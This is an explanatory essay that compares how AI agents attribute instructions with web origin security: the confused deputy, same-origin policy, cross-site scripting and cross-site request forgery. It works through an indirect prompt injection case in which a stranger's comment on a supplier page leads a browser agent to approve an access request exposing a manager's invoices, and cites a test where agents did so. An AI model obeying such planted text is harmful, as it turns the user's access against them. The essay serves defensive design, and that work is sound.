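# How AI Agents Can Tell Who Is Instructing Them: Lessons from Web Origin Security

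## What does it mean to ask who gave an agent an instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some input, chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. People use agents to write code, sort mail, fill in forms and browse the web, and for most of this work the agent needs its user's logins, files and permissions. It also reads a lot of text that the user did not write, such as web pages, emails and the output of other programs, and some of that text contains instructions. Attribution means working out which party an instruction came from. An agent that gets this wrong can follow a stranger's instructions using its user's access.

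Browsers had a similar problem much earlier. A browser also holds its user's logins while it runs code from sites the user has no reason to trust. Browser makers responded with the same-origin policy, which ties authority to a site's address, and attackers then found several ways around it. Agents now face their own version of the problem, many of them inside a browser.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt begins with a system message, a list of available tools and some general instructions. It then includes a message about which files and networks the agent may use, any settings from the developer, standing instructions that Codex collects from several places, and a description of the folder it is working in. The user's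 request comes last.

The model reads all of this and returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, Codex runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

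Browser agents follow the same pattern. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains that at each step, the software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns actions such as clicking or typing, and the software performs them in the browser. The user states the task once, at the start, and everything the model receives after that is page content.

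The developer's settings, the user's task, the text of web pages and the results of tools all reach the model as one long sequence, with some labels. In Codex, each message in the opening prompt has one of four roles, which are, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user and assistant (the model itself). But a role doesn't reliably show who wrote a message. For instance, Codex itself writes the message about the working folder but gives it the role of user. Tool output carries a marker that links it to the call that produced it. This identifies the tool, but not who wrote the text that the tool fetched.

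Long conversations make it harder to trace an instruction to its source. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an early version of Codex let users run a command that made the model summarise the conversation. Codex then replaced the history with that summary, which was an assistant message. In a design like this, a sentence from a web page can end up in a message attributed to the model.

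### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is a function that the model can call through the surrounding software, such as one that searches the web, queries a database, or sends a message. Developers used to connect each tool to each application separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard that gives them a common way to make these connections. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

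MCP has three parts. The host is the application the user runs. A server is a program that offers tools, perhaps for a calendar or a company database. For each server, the host creates a client that connects only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange between client and server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description and a specification of its inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server, and the server's result goes back to the model.

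The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it lets application makers design the interface as they like. The agent's other safeguards may not cover these tools. In Codex, for example, Bolin points out that the sandbox that restricts shell commands does not extend to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

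Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and combines the context from all the servers. Isolating the servers protects each one's data from the others, but it does little to help the agent tell who gave an instruction, because text from a calendar server and text from a database server still end up in the same prompt.

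### A supplier's page with a stranger's note

Suppose an office manager is logged in to webmail, a file store and an accounting service in a browser. The manager asks a browser agent to summarise a page where a supplier has posted its new delivery terms. In the page's comment section, someone who works for neither company has left a short note that looks like routine office advice. The commenter links to an access request in the accounting service and presents it as a leftover step in the move to the new terms. Approving the request would let an outside company read the manager's invoices.

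The manager wanted a summary and doesn't know about the access request. The agent reads the note and the delivery terms in the same pass. Hossen built a similar test around a page about billing exports, and the agents pressed the approval button.

### Three questions about one request

If the manager's agent presses that button too, the accounting service receives a request from the manager's browser, under the manager's login. This request raises three separate questions: whose account it used, what caused it, and who authorised it.

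Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. For agents, a principal is a party on whose authority the agent acts, such as the user, the company that deploys the agent, or a website. Authority here means the ability to access a resource, for example to read a file or change a setting. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished two acts that people easily confuse. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorizing means granting a principal access to something.

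The accounting service has authenticated the manager, and correctly. That settles whose account it is and nothing else.

It is harder to say what caused the request. The web partly answers this with a header that a browser can attach to a request. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines this header as naming the origin or origins (roughly, the sites) that caused the browser to send the request, and allows for cases in which several contribute. The manager's case has several causes of different kinds. The manager's task sent the agent to the page, the supplier hosts the page, the stranger wrote the note, and the model acted on it. Because the agent pressed a genuine button on the accounting service's own page, the header would accurately name the accounting service but show none of these causes.

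Nobody authorised the request. The manager had authorised the agent only to read and summarise, and the stranger had no right to grant access to the manager's invoices.

The three answers can differ without anything being wrong. When a clerk pays an invoice because a manager signed it off, the account is the clerk's, the cause is the invoice and the authority is the manager's. Agents would be useless if outside text could not affect what they do, since a summary has to depend on what is on the page. The trouble starts when an outside party's text is enough to make an agent take an action that should require authorisation. Attribution connects the second question to the third by tracing an instruction to a principal, so that someone or something can check whether that principal was entitled to give it.

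### The compiler that served two masters

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, before the web existed. In it, he told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people were using, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX and gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing information was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output.

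One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

People often tell a shorter version in which the compiler has permission to write to the billing file because it does the billing. The original is more instructive because nobody at Tymshare set out to give the compiler that permission. The compiler got it because it was allowed to write to the directory where the billing file was stored.

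Hardy then explained why the obvious fixes would fail. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not ban writes to SYSX either, because that directory did not have a name yet when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file in the directory exposed. In his account, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later added the licence.

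Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, but could not specify which one to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program in this position, which uses one party's authority to do what another party requested.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of what Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. The licence took effect whenever the compiler tried to open a file in SYSX, including the one time a user had picked the file. A browser login works in much the same way. The browser attaches it to requests to the accounting service whether the manager, a script or an agent triggered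 them.

Tymshare's engineers first tried to patch the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But the engineers soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities, and that the system had kinds of authority other than file access.

Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. In a capability system, the compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. Each ticket identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it, and the compiler couldn't write to the file using only its name, so the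 user couldn't trick the compiler into overwriting it.

Miller and colleagues explain why it matters to keep the name of a thing together with the right to use it. If the two travel through a system separately, some program has to match them up again, and it can then use one party's right on something another party chose. Requiring programs to select which authority they use is not enough, because a program that tries each of its permissions until one works risks the same confusion. They also concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

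This distinction appears in current agent software. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers no longer keep a session from one call to the next, so a shopping tool might return an identifier for a basket, which the model passes back when it adds an item. Under the protocol's design guidance, such an identifier on a server that checks logins "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. This stops one customer from reaching into another's basket. It would not have protected the manager's invoices, because that request came from the manager's own account and the manager is entitled to approve it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* takes the capability idea further for AI agents. It calls for grants that state explicitly which action an agent may perform on which resource, instead of authority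 based on identity or role.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text from a party without authority as an instruction. The term dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate a passage that contained instructions, and the model followed them. Goodside had typed both the task and the passage, so no harm resulted. The stranger's note on the supplier's page is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the AI system writes text that the system later processes.

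Whether a sentence counts as prompt injection depends on who wrote it and what that person was entitled to ask for. If the manager had typed the same request into the agent's task box, it would have been an ordinary instruction. This is one reason filters that look for suspicious phrases do badly. The note doesn't have to contain any, and an attacker can always reword it.

Programmers have solved a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name or an address, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database cannot mistake data for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix. A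 model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and has no built-in division between instructions and data. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* instead classes the attack as social engineering, like a phishing email. If that is right, better training is very valuable, because a more discerning agent should fall for the note less often. But if the agent is a deputy that anyone can confuse, it is safer to limit what the agent can do while reading a stranger's text, however discerning it is.

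Hardy's compiler was easier to fix in one respect, because it had separate code for statistics and debugging output, and a programmer could give each piece its own ticket. A language model has no such separation, since the manager's task and the stranger's note go into the same prompt and the same computation turns both into the next action. If the model were given a set of tickets, it would still have to decide which ticket goes with which sentence, and the stranger's note could sway that decision.

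## How did browsers come to tie authority to origins?

Browser makers tied authority to origins instead of using tickets like Hardy's. Under the same-origin policy, a script can use whatever came from the same place as the page it runs in. The rule began as a restriction on one company's scripting language, and browser makers and standards writers spent the next two decades extending and repairing it.

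### Scripts and frames in Netscape Navigator

In March 1996, Netscape released version 2.0 of its Navigator browser, which added JavaScript and frames. JavaScript let a page's author include small programs, called scripts, that the browser ran on the visitor's computer. Frames let a page display a second page inside it, which could come from another company's server. A script could now run next to a document that the script's author should not have been able to read.

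From the first version of JavaScript, Navigator did not let a script from one server read the properties of documents from another. Netscape's *JavaScript Security* (1998), a chapter of the company's guide for developers, explains that this protected private information such as a user's session history. Netscape applied the rule to a list of particular properties, and in JavaScript 1.1 the list omitted named forms. Version 1.2 protected them, at the risk of breaking existing pages.

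Netscape also tried alternatives. It briefly offered a way to track private data as scripts passed it around, but dropped this in favour of signed scripts. A developer could digitally sign a script, and a user who trusted the signer could let the script do more, such as read files or send email. The principal was then a company or a person, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask who is behind a program. But scripts on the same page can rewrite each other's functions, so Netscape gave a page only the principals that had signed every script on it. One unsigned script could therefore take away the extra powers of all the others. Under the same rule, the office manager's agent would lose the manager's authority as soon as it read the stranger's note.

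Other browsers adopted the same-origin rule with variations. Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* compares several of them. In some, the port numbers (explained below) used in the check started over from zero once they grew too large. The browsers also differed on whether a web page stored on the user's disk could read unrelated files there.

### Scheme, host and port

Barth set out the principles in RFC 6454, a standards document that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in December 2011, more than fifteen years after Navigator 2.0. He wrote that the model had "evolved largely organically" as many separate web technologies converged on it.

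An origin has three parts. The scheme is the start of the address, usually "http" or its encrypted version "https". The host is the name of the machine, such as grades.example.edu. The port is a number that identifies one service on that machine, and each scheme has a default port that addresses normally leave out. Two addresses have the same origin if all three parts match.

| First address | Second address | Same origin? | Reason |
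|---|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | The path does not count |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |
| `http://example.com/` | `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host |

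Netscape's guide gives the opposite answer for the second pair, because it treated an explicit port 80 as a different port.

Browsers compare the scheme because someone who controls the network can alter an unencrypted page on its way to the user. If browsers ignored the scheme, the altered page could read and change the encrypted pages of the same site. Browsers compare the full host name because different machines under one domain often belong to people who don't trust each other. For example, a university might run its grading system at one host and let students publish pages at another.

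Barth also considered treating every address as its own principal and requiring explicit consent before any two could interact. He rejected this as too cumbersome because a web application usually consists of many files that have to work together. The origin is a compromise that covers more than one page but often less than a whole organisation.

Browser makers now follow the HTML Standard, which a group called WHATWG maintains. In a message that Nottingham (2021) quotes, Roy Fielding complained that WHATWG had abandoned RFC 6454 "before the ink dried". But WHATWG kept the RFC's central idea. Under WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, browsers still assume that parties with the same origin trust each other and have the same authority, and they treat parties with different origins as potentially hostile. The document also defines opaque origins, which have no address and match only themselves. A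 site can use one to isolate a page it doesn't trust from the rest of its origin.

### How content gets its authority

A page's author decides whom to trust by writing addresses into the page. If the page loads a script from another company's address, the browser runs that script with the page's own authority. In Barth's terms, the page has declared that it trusts whatever comes back from that address. A login form similarly declares trust in the address it sends the password to.

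A script's origin does not necessarily identify who wrote it. *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) gives the example of Yelp, a review site that used Google's maps to show restaurants. To let users click a marker to see a review, Yelp had to load Google's script into its own pages. The script then ran with Yelp's privileges, so Google could have changed Yelp's reviews or taken its customers' information, and the browser would have attributed these actions to Yelp.

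Browsers give some content no authority. An image cannot read anything else in its origin, whereas an HTML document (an ordinary web page) and the scripts in it have the origin's full authority. Browsers tell images and HTML documents apart by the media type, a label that the server sends with each file. A site that accepts uploads from strangers can therefore reduce the risk by serving them as images, because the browser will not run an image as a program, whatever it shows.

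The protection depends on browsers respecting the label. Some servers send wrong labels, so some browsers guessed a file's type from its contents. Barth warns that a browser that guesses carelessly can mistake an image for an HTML document and give a stranger's upload the authority of the site hosting it.

### Reading and sending

Browsers generally don't let a page read information from another origin, but they do let it send information there. For example, a script on the supplier's site could make the manager's browser send a request to the accounting service, but the script could not read the reply.

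The rule is lopsided because following a link to another site sends that site a request, so a browser that blocked all such requests would make those links useless. Browsers instead limit the form of these requests, for instance by stopping ordinary pages from adding custom headers. Barth acknowledges that even these limited requests make cross-site request forgery possible.

The ban on reading has gaps too. A page may display another origin's images, apply its style sheets, run its scripts and show its pages in a frame. The page usually cannot examine what it has loaded, but it can still learn some information, such as an image's height and width.

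### Student pages and finer divisions

Origins are too coarse to protect the university's students from each other. Suppose students publish their pages at addresses such as `https://example.edu/~student/`. The grading system is safe from these pages if it has its own host, but the pages all share one origin because they differ only in the path, which isn't part of the origin. A script on one student's page can therefore read and rewrite any other student's page. Barth calls the size of the origin, in some sense, "a historical artifact" of how the model developed.

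The natural repair, giving different pages in an origin different privileges, provides no security because pages in the same origin can control each other. Browsers had already tried it with cookies, the small files that usually keep a user logged in. A site could attach a path to a cookie so that only pages under that path could read it. Jackson and Barth's *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins*, also from 2008, explained that a page with the wrong path could act through a page with the right one. People had known about the problem for years, and the eventual response was to declare cookie paths a convenience rather than a security feature.

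Jackson and Barth found the same flaw in several other browser features. For example, browsers withheld the lock icon from an encrypted page that loaded a script over an unencrypted connection, because an attacker on the network could have replaced the script. But the attacker's script could also alter other pages in the same origin, and those pages kept their locks.

A more thorough repair would split the origin itself, so that pages with different privileges couldn't control each other. This often fails too, because pages load scripts and send data by address, and the address usually doesn't include the new distinction. For example, one proposal added the server's cryptographic key to the origin, so that the browser would treat an impostor using the same host name as a different origin. But an impostor could let the genuine page load and then answer only its request for a script. The script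 would run with the page's authority, because the address couldn't specify which key the server should have.

Jackson and Barth recommended three ways out:

- **Embrace the origin.** Grant a new privilege to every page in an origin or to none. Most new browser features already worked this way.
- **Extend the address.** Put the distinction into the address, for instance by including the server's key, so that pages can state exactly whom they trust.
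- **Destroy the offending content.** Refuse to load anything that lacks the required property. A site could ask the browser to reject all unencrypted scripts, for example.

A university can already give each student a separate origin by assigning each one a separate host name. Browsers can also enforce divisions finer than the origin if they control what crosses them. Jackson and Barth helped Mozilla do this for signed pages in Firefox, which then blocked those pages from loading scripts without the same signature.

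Labelling two web pages differently achieved nothing while one could still act through the other. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to label the parts of an agent's prompt.

### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is an attack that gives a stranger's text the authority of an origin. Many sites display text from the public, such as comments and reviews. If a site does this carelessly, a commenter can include a script in the comment. The browser receives the script as part of the site's page and runs it with the site's authority. The same-origin check works as designed, because the script did come from the site's origin.

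Barth gives the example of a site that holds medical records, which such a script might be able to read. He blames ambient authority, because the script gets its power from the page's address. If the script could use only the objects it could name, he argues, it could not do this harm.

The stranger's note on the supplier's page resembles cross-site scripting, but it could do more damage. A script hidden in the note would get only the supplier's authority, so it couldn't read the manager's invoices at the accounting service. But if the manager's agent follows instructions in the note, the stranger can make use of every account the agent can reach.

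### Letting other origins in

Related sites often needed to share data, so Netscape provided an early exception to the same-origin rule. A page at `www.company.com could` set a property called `document.domain` to `company.com`, and the browser would then use the shorter name in its checks. WHATWG now warns developers against this because browsers ignore ports once pages use the exception, so a stranger who can run a server on another port of a shared machine may be able to access those pages. WHATWG is removing the feature but expects this to take many years.

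Newer browser mechanisms keep origins separate and make sharing explicit. With cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a service can let other origins read its replies, typically by naming the origins it accepts. By default, browsers block other origins from reading those replies.

The other main channel, postMessage, lets a script in one window or frame send a message to another. The browser attaches the sender's true origin, so the recipient does not have to rely on the message's contents to identify the sender. At first the sender had no such guarantee about the recipient. Barth and colleagues showed that an attacker could replace the page in a frame just before a message arrived and receive the message instead. They proposed that senders name the origin they are writing to, so the browser delivers the message only if the frame still holds a page from that origin. The main browsers adopted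 their proposal.

That gave recipients accurate attribution automatically, but many ignored it. *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, a 2013 paper by Son and Shmatikov, examined the front pages of the 10,000 most popular websites and found 2,245 hosts that used postMessage. Because sites share so much code, these hosts used only 136 distinct message receivers. Of these, 65 receivers, used on 1,585 hosts, never checked where a message came from, and another 14 had checks that a malicious site could get past. The missing and faulty checks left 84 hosts open to attack, including by cross-site scripting.

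Even a correct origin check would not have solved the problem for some recipients. A company that supplies a widget to other sites may want the widget to accept messages only from the company's own script on the host page. But every script on that page has the page's origin, and Son and Shmatikov knew of no browser mechanism that could distinguish the company's script from the others.

### Separate processes

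For a long time, a single bug in the browser could undo all of these rules. Browsers ran pages in renderer processes, programs with few privileges that draw pages and run their scripts. One renderer process could hold pages from several sites, and the browser relied on the process's own code to keep them apart. An attacker who found a bug in that code could take over the process and read everything in it. Then researchers discovered Spectre, a type of attack that exploits the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. It let a script read other data in its process without any bug in the browser.

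*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google's Chrome responded. Chrome gives each site its own renderer processes, and a more privileged browser process records which process belongs to which site. If a renderer requests another site's cookies, the browser process denies the request. It can also treat the request as a sign that an attacker has taken over the renderer, and shut the renderer down. The attacker can't change the browser process's record, so a compromised renderer can no longer gain access by claiming to belong to another site.

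Even with pages in separate processes, a page can request another site's private data as if it were an image. The image fails to display, but the data has already reached the memory of the page's process. Chrome therefore blocks certain types of file, such as HTML documents, before they reach the process. Some sites label their scripts as HTML and would stop working if Chrome relied on the media type alone, so in most cases it blocks a file only if the first part of the contents matches the media type.

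Chrome's engineers had to assign pages to processes by site, a coarser unit than the origin. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain, so `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. This was largely because pages changed their origin through `document.domain` in up to 13.4% of page loads. Under this rule, the university's grading system and its students' pages could share a process, although they have different origins.

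The project took five years, changed or added about 450,000 lines of code, and increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13%. In the six months after the launch in mid-2018, Chrome received two reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, compared with nine in the six months before. These are small numbers, but Reis and colleagues also found 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let attackers read pages from other origins, and site isolation is designed to contain such bugs.

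According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome now isolates all sites on desktop computers, but only those that users log in to on Android. Mozilla began introducing site isolation in Firefox in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) described the earlier patches for Spectre as a "band-aid" and quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that only separate processes could provide the necessary protection.

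Site isolation does not prevent cross-site scripting. An attacker's script arrives inside one of the site's own pages, so the browser runs it in that site's process and lets it read that site's data.

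## Why did cross-site request forgery work against sites that followed the rules?

Separate processes help stop one site from reading another's data, but a site can still make the browser send requests to other sites. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker's site makes the browser send a request to a service where the user is logged in, and the service carries it out as though the user had asked. This can happen even if the service checks the login correctly and the browser enforces the same-origin policy. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) placed CSRF among the twenty most exploited security vulnerabilities of 2007.

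### How a forged request works

Suppose the office manager logs in to the accounting service. The service gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request. To let an outside company read the invoices, the manager would normally submit a form on the service's site.

Later, the manager opens an attacker's page in another tab. This page has its own form, already filled in and addressed to the accounting service, and a script submits it without the manager noticing. The browser attaches the manager's cookie because the request is going to the accounting service, regardless of which page sent it. The service recognises the cookie, finds the manager's account and grants the access.

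The attack works even though the attacker never sees the cookie or the service's reply, because the cookie identifies the account to use but not who made the request.

According to MDN's web developer guide *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a site is vulnerable if requests can change something on it, it relies only on cookies to check who sent them, and an attacker can predict what a valid request contains. An ordinary site with logins and forms could meet all three conditions without breaking any rule. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Valsorda, 2025) classifies the attack as a confused deputy problem, with the browser as the deputy.

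Some attackers don't need a site of their own. Many forums let users post an image by giving its address, which the browser then fetches. An attacker can instead give an address that triggers an action on another site when fetched. Under the HTTP standard, GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and images, should not have such side effects. Sites that followed this rule were safe from forged images but not from forged forms, which can use POST, a method meant for making changes.

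Gmail had a CSRF flaw in late 2007. Barth and colleagues reported that an attacker had used it to forward one man's email and then take over his domain name, though they added in a footnote that he later repudiated the incident.

### Logging the victim in as the attacker

The same paper introduced a variation called login CSRF, in which the attacker's page submits a service's login form with the attacker's username and password. The victim's browser stores the new session cookie, and the victim carries on using the service in the attacker's account.

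The service now saves the victim's activity to an account that the attacker can open, even though the attacker hasn't touched the victim's own account. On a search engine that saves search histories, the attacker could log in later and read the victim's searches. On PayPal, a dishonest merchant could switch a customer to the merchant's account during a payment, so that the customer added a credit card to that account.

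Google's customisable home page, iGoogle, had a more serious problem. Users could add small programs to their home pages, and some of these ran with Google's authority, so Google asked users to decide whether to trust them. An attacker could add a malicious program to their own home page, approve it, and then log the victim in to the attacker's account. The victim's browser would then run the program, although the victim had never approved it. In response, Google stopped developers from creating new programs of this type and began testing a defence for its login form.

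In ordinary CSRF, the service uses the victim's account for a request the victim never made. In login CSRF, the victim does make the search or payment, but the service records it under the attacker's account. The service can't detect either mistake by checking the cookie, because the cookie is valid in both cases.

### Tokens, custom headers and the Referer

Sites in 2008 had three main defences, and Barth and colleagues found weaknesses in all of them.

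The most popular defense was a secret token. The service puts an unpredictable value in each of its forms and rejects any submission without it. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the service's form, so the attacker can't copy the value. A token is a little like Hardy's tickets, because the request must include something the attacker can't make up.

But a token protects a site only while it stays secret. NoForge, a tool that added tokens to sites automatically, also put them in links to other sites, which could then use the tokens to forge requests. It missed forms that scripts created in the browser. Developers who added tokens by hand often forgot the login form, because before login there is no session to tie a token to.

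Another defence relied on a custom header. A page normally can't add one to a request to another origin, so a service can treat the header as a sign that its own page sent the request. This works only if the site uses scripts to send every request that changes something, which rules out ordinary forms. Checking the format of the data is a similar defence, but it can fail. The dating site OkCupid sent its data in JSON, a format that other sites' forms normally can't produce. Willison recounts that in 2021 Yan Zhu found a way to make a form's output pass for JSON.

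The third defence used the Referer header (misspelled in the HTTP standard), in which the browser gives the address of the page that started the request. This is much closer to the information the service needs. But the full address can reveal private information, such as a user's search terms or the names of a company's internal projects, so some networks remove the header. If a service accepts requests without the header, an attacker can get in by making the browser leave it out, a weakness that Facebook's login form had. If the service rejects them, it also shuts out honest users whose networks remove the header.

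To find out how many users that would affect, Barth and colleagues spent $100 on each of two advertising networks. Over four days in April 2008 they bought 283,945 ad impressions, which reached 163,767 IP addresses. Each ad made the browser send requests to two servers in their laboratory, over both HTTP and encrypted HTTPS, and the servers recorded whether the Referer arrived.

The Referer header was missing for roughly 3 to 11% of users over HTTP, but for only 0.05 to 0.22% over HTTPS. The researchers concluded that networks were usually responsible, because network equipment can remove a header from unencrypted traffic but generally can't alter encrypted traffic. Privacy seemed to be the reason, as the header was missing more often when a request crossed from one domain to another. A custom header they tested got through more than 99.8% of the time, even over HTTP, which suggests that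 networks removed the Referer because of its contents and not because they blocked extra headers in general.

The rates differed between the two advertising networks, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the web of 2008. Still, the gap between HTTP and HTTPS was large enough that a site using HTTPS could require the Referer and lose very few users. This was especially useful for login forms, which usually used HTTPS already.

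### The Origin header

For the longer term, Barth and colleagues proposed a header called Origin, which contains only the scheme, host and port. The accounting service would learn that a request came from the attacker's site, but not which page the manager had been reading. The service would accept changes only through POST requests and reject any whose Origin header named an unwelcome site. This would also protect login forms, since the check doesn't depend on a session.

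Browsers that supported the Origin header would always include it in POST requests, sending the value "null" when they could not determine the origin. An attacker therefore could not make a new browser look like an old one by suppressing the header. Adding the header to WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, took only eight lines of code, and checking it on a server took three lines of firewall rules.

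Barth later defined this header in RFC 6454 as listing the origins that "caused" a request, and left each browser feature that can send requests to define what counts as a cause. If one site starts a request and another redirects it, the RFC allows but does not require the browser to list both. A service that receives both origins could refuse the request if either was unwelcome. In practice, Valsorda explains, a redirect between origins can change the header's value to "null", which gives the service a reason to be suspicious but doesn't identify the origins involved.

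Browsers also leave the header out of some requests. Van Kesteren (2018), who edits the standard that now governs such requests, recalled that Barth had tried sending it with every request but that this was incompatible with existing websites.

### Withholding the cookie

Not everyone thought services should have to check requests. Roy Fielding argued in 2009, in a remark that Willison quotes, that a well-designed service should be able to receive requests from any site. If browsers made this dangerous by sending stored logins with those requests, he said, "the obvious fix is within the browser".

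SameSite cookies come close to the fix Fielding had in mind. When a service sets a cookie, it can tell the browser when to send it:

- **Strict:** The browser leaves the cookie out of every request that comes from another site. This is safe but inconvenient, because a manager who followed a link from webmail to the accounting service would appear to be logged out.
- **Lax:** The browser also sends the cookie when the user follows a link from another site, but not when another site submits a form by POST.
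- **None:** The browser sends the cookie whichever site the request comes from.

In 2020, Google's Chrome began to treat cookies without a SameSite setting as Lax. In principle, this would have protected millions of people using sites whose developers had done nothing about CSRF. But it broke some sites, especially those with single sign-on, where one site logs the user in to another, so Chrome relaxed the rule for a cookie's first two minutes. According to a comment that Willison (2024) reproduces, Mozilla's engineers concluded in 2021 that they could not release the new default without a similar exception, and that many of the attacks would still work with that exception in place.

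Mozilla's *[meta] Enable sameSite=lax by default* shows that developers turned on the Lax default for Firefox 96 anyway, reversed the change after it broke sites, and eventually gave up. Firefox still treats cookies without a SameSite setting as None, and a developer wrote that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025. Safari hasn't adopted the Lax default either, according to web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained*. Valsorda judges that the rollout "mostly failed" and that browser defaults are not an effective defence against CSRF.

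Services can still set SameSite to Lax or Strict, but MDN recommends this only alongside another defence. Some web frameworks can treat a GET request as a POST request, which gets around Lax. SameSite also compares sites rather than origins, so if a university put its students' pages at `students.example.edu`, a student's page could still forge a request to `grades.example.edu`, and the browser would attach the cookie even under Strict.

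### Fetch Metadata

Google proposed another approach, Fetch Metadata, in 2019. The browser adds headers that describe how a request came about, and the service decides how to handle the request. The most important header for CSRF is `Sec-Fetch-Site`, which has four values: `same-origin`, `same-site`, `cross-site` and `none`. `none` means that the user started the request directly, for instance by typing an address or opening a bookmark. Other headers describe the kind of request and what the browser will do with the reply, such as display it as an image.

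W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) prevents a page's scripts from changing these headers. The browser also checks every address in a chain of redirects, so it still labels a request `cross-site` if the request starts at the accounting service, passes through the attacker's site and returns. RFC 6454 would have let the browser list all the origins involved, whereas Sec-Fetch-Site reports only the most distant relationship among them. That single value is less informative but easier to check, because the service doesn't have to work out its own origin or keep a list of acceptable ones.

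The value `none` marks requests caused directly by the user, a category the specification calls "somewhat poorly defined". The specification still suggests that services may trust these requests because no particular site is responsible for them. That is reasonable when only the user can type into the address bar.

Safari was the last major browser to add Fetch metadata headers, in March 2023, according to Web Platform DX's *Fetch metadata request headers*. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) studies how well the headers work and how many sites use them.

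They first built a formal model. It reduces each request *r* to its HTTP method and three Fetch Metadata values, and a policy *P* accepts or rejects the request on that basis. If *A* is the set of requests that would serve for a given attack, and *C* is the set that the attacker can make a browser send, then the attacks that succeed are

{ *r* ∈ *C* ∩ *A* : *P* accepts *r* }.

A policy gives complete protection if this set is empty. For CSRF, *A* consists of cross-site requests that use POST, PUT or DELETE, the methods for changing things. The Resource Isolation Policy, a common rule, rejects every cross-site request except those that simply open a page, as when someone follows a link. It therefore rejects every request in *A*, which makes the protection complete. The rule also seems practical, since only 3% of endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) needed an exemption in an earlier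 case study of more than 500 Google services.

The word "complete" depends on the researchers' definition of the attack, which excludes forged GET requests. Yet they cite a finding that popular websites use GET for around 10% of the operations that change something. They also note that the policy doesn't stop an attacker on another host of the same site.

Bernardo and colleagues then scanned the million most popular websites between June and August 2025. They couldn't see directly whether a site checked these headers, so they inferred it from the site's responses. They collected up to 50 endpoints from each site, sent each one normal-looking requests, then requests with headers that a policy should reject, and compared the responses. When they found a difference, they repeated the test ten times and counted the endpoint only if the difference appeared at least nine times.

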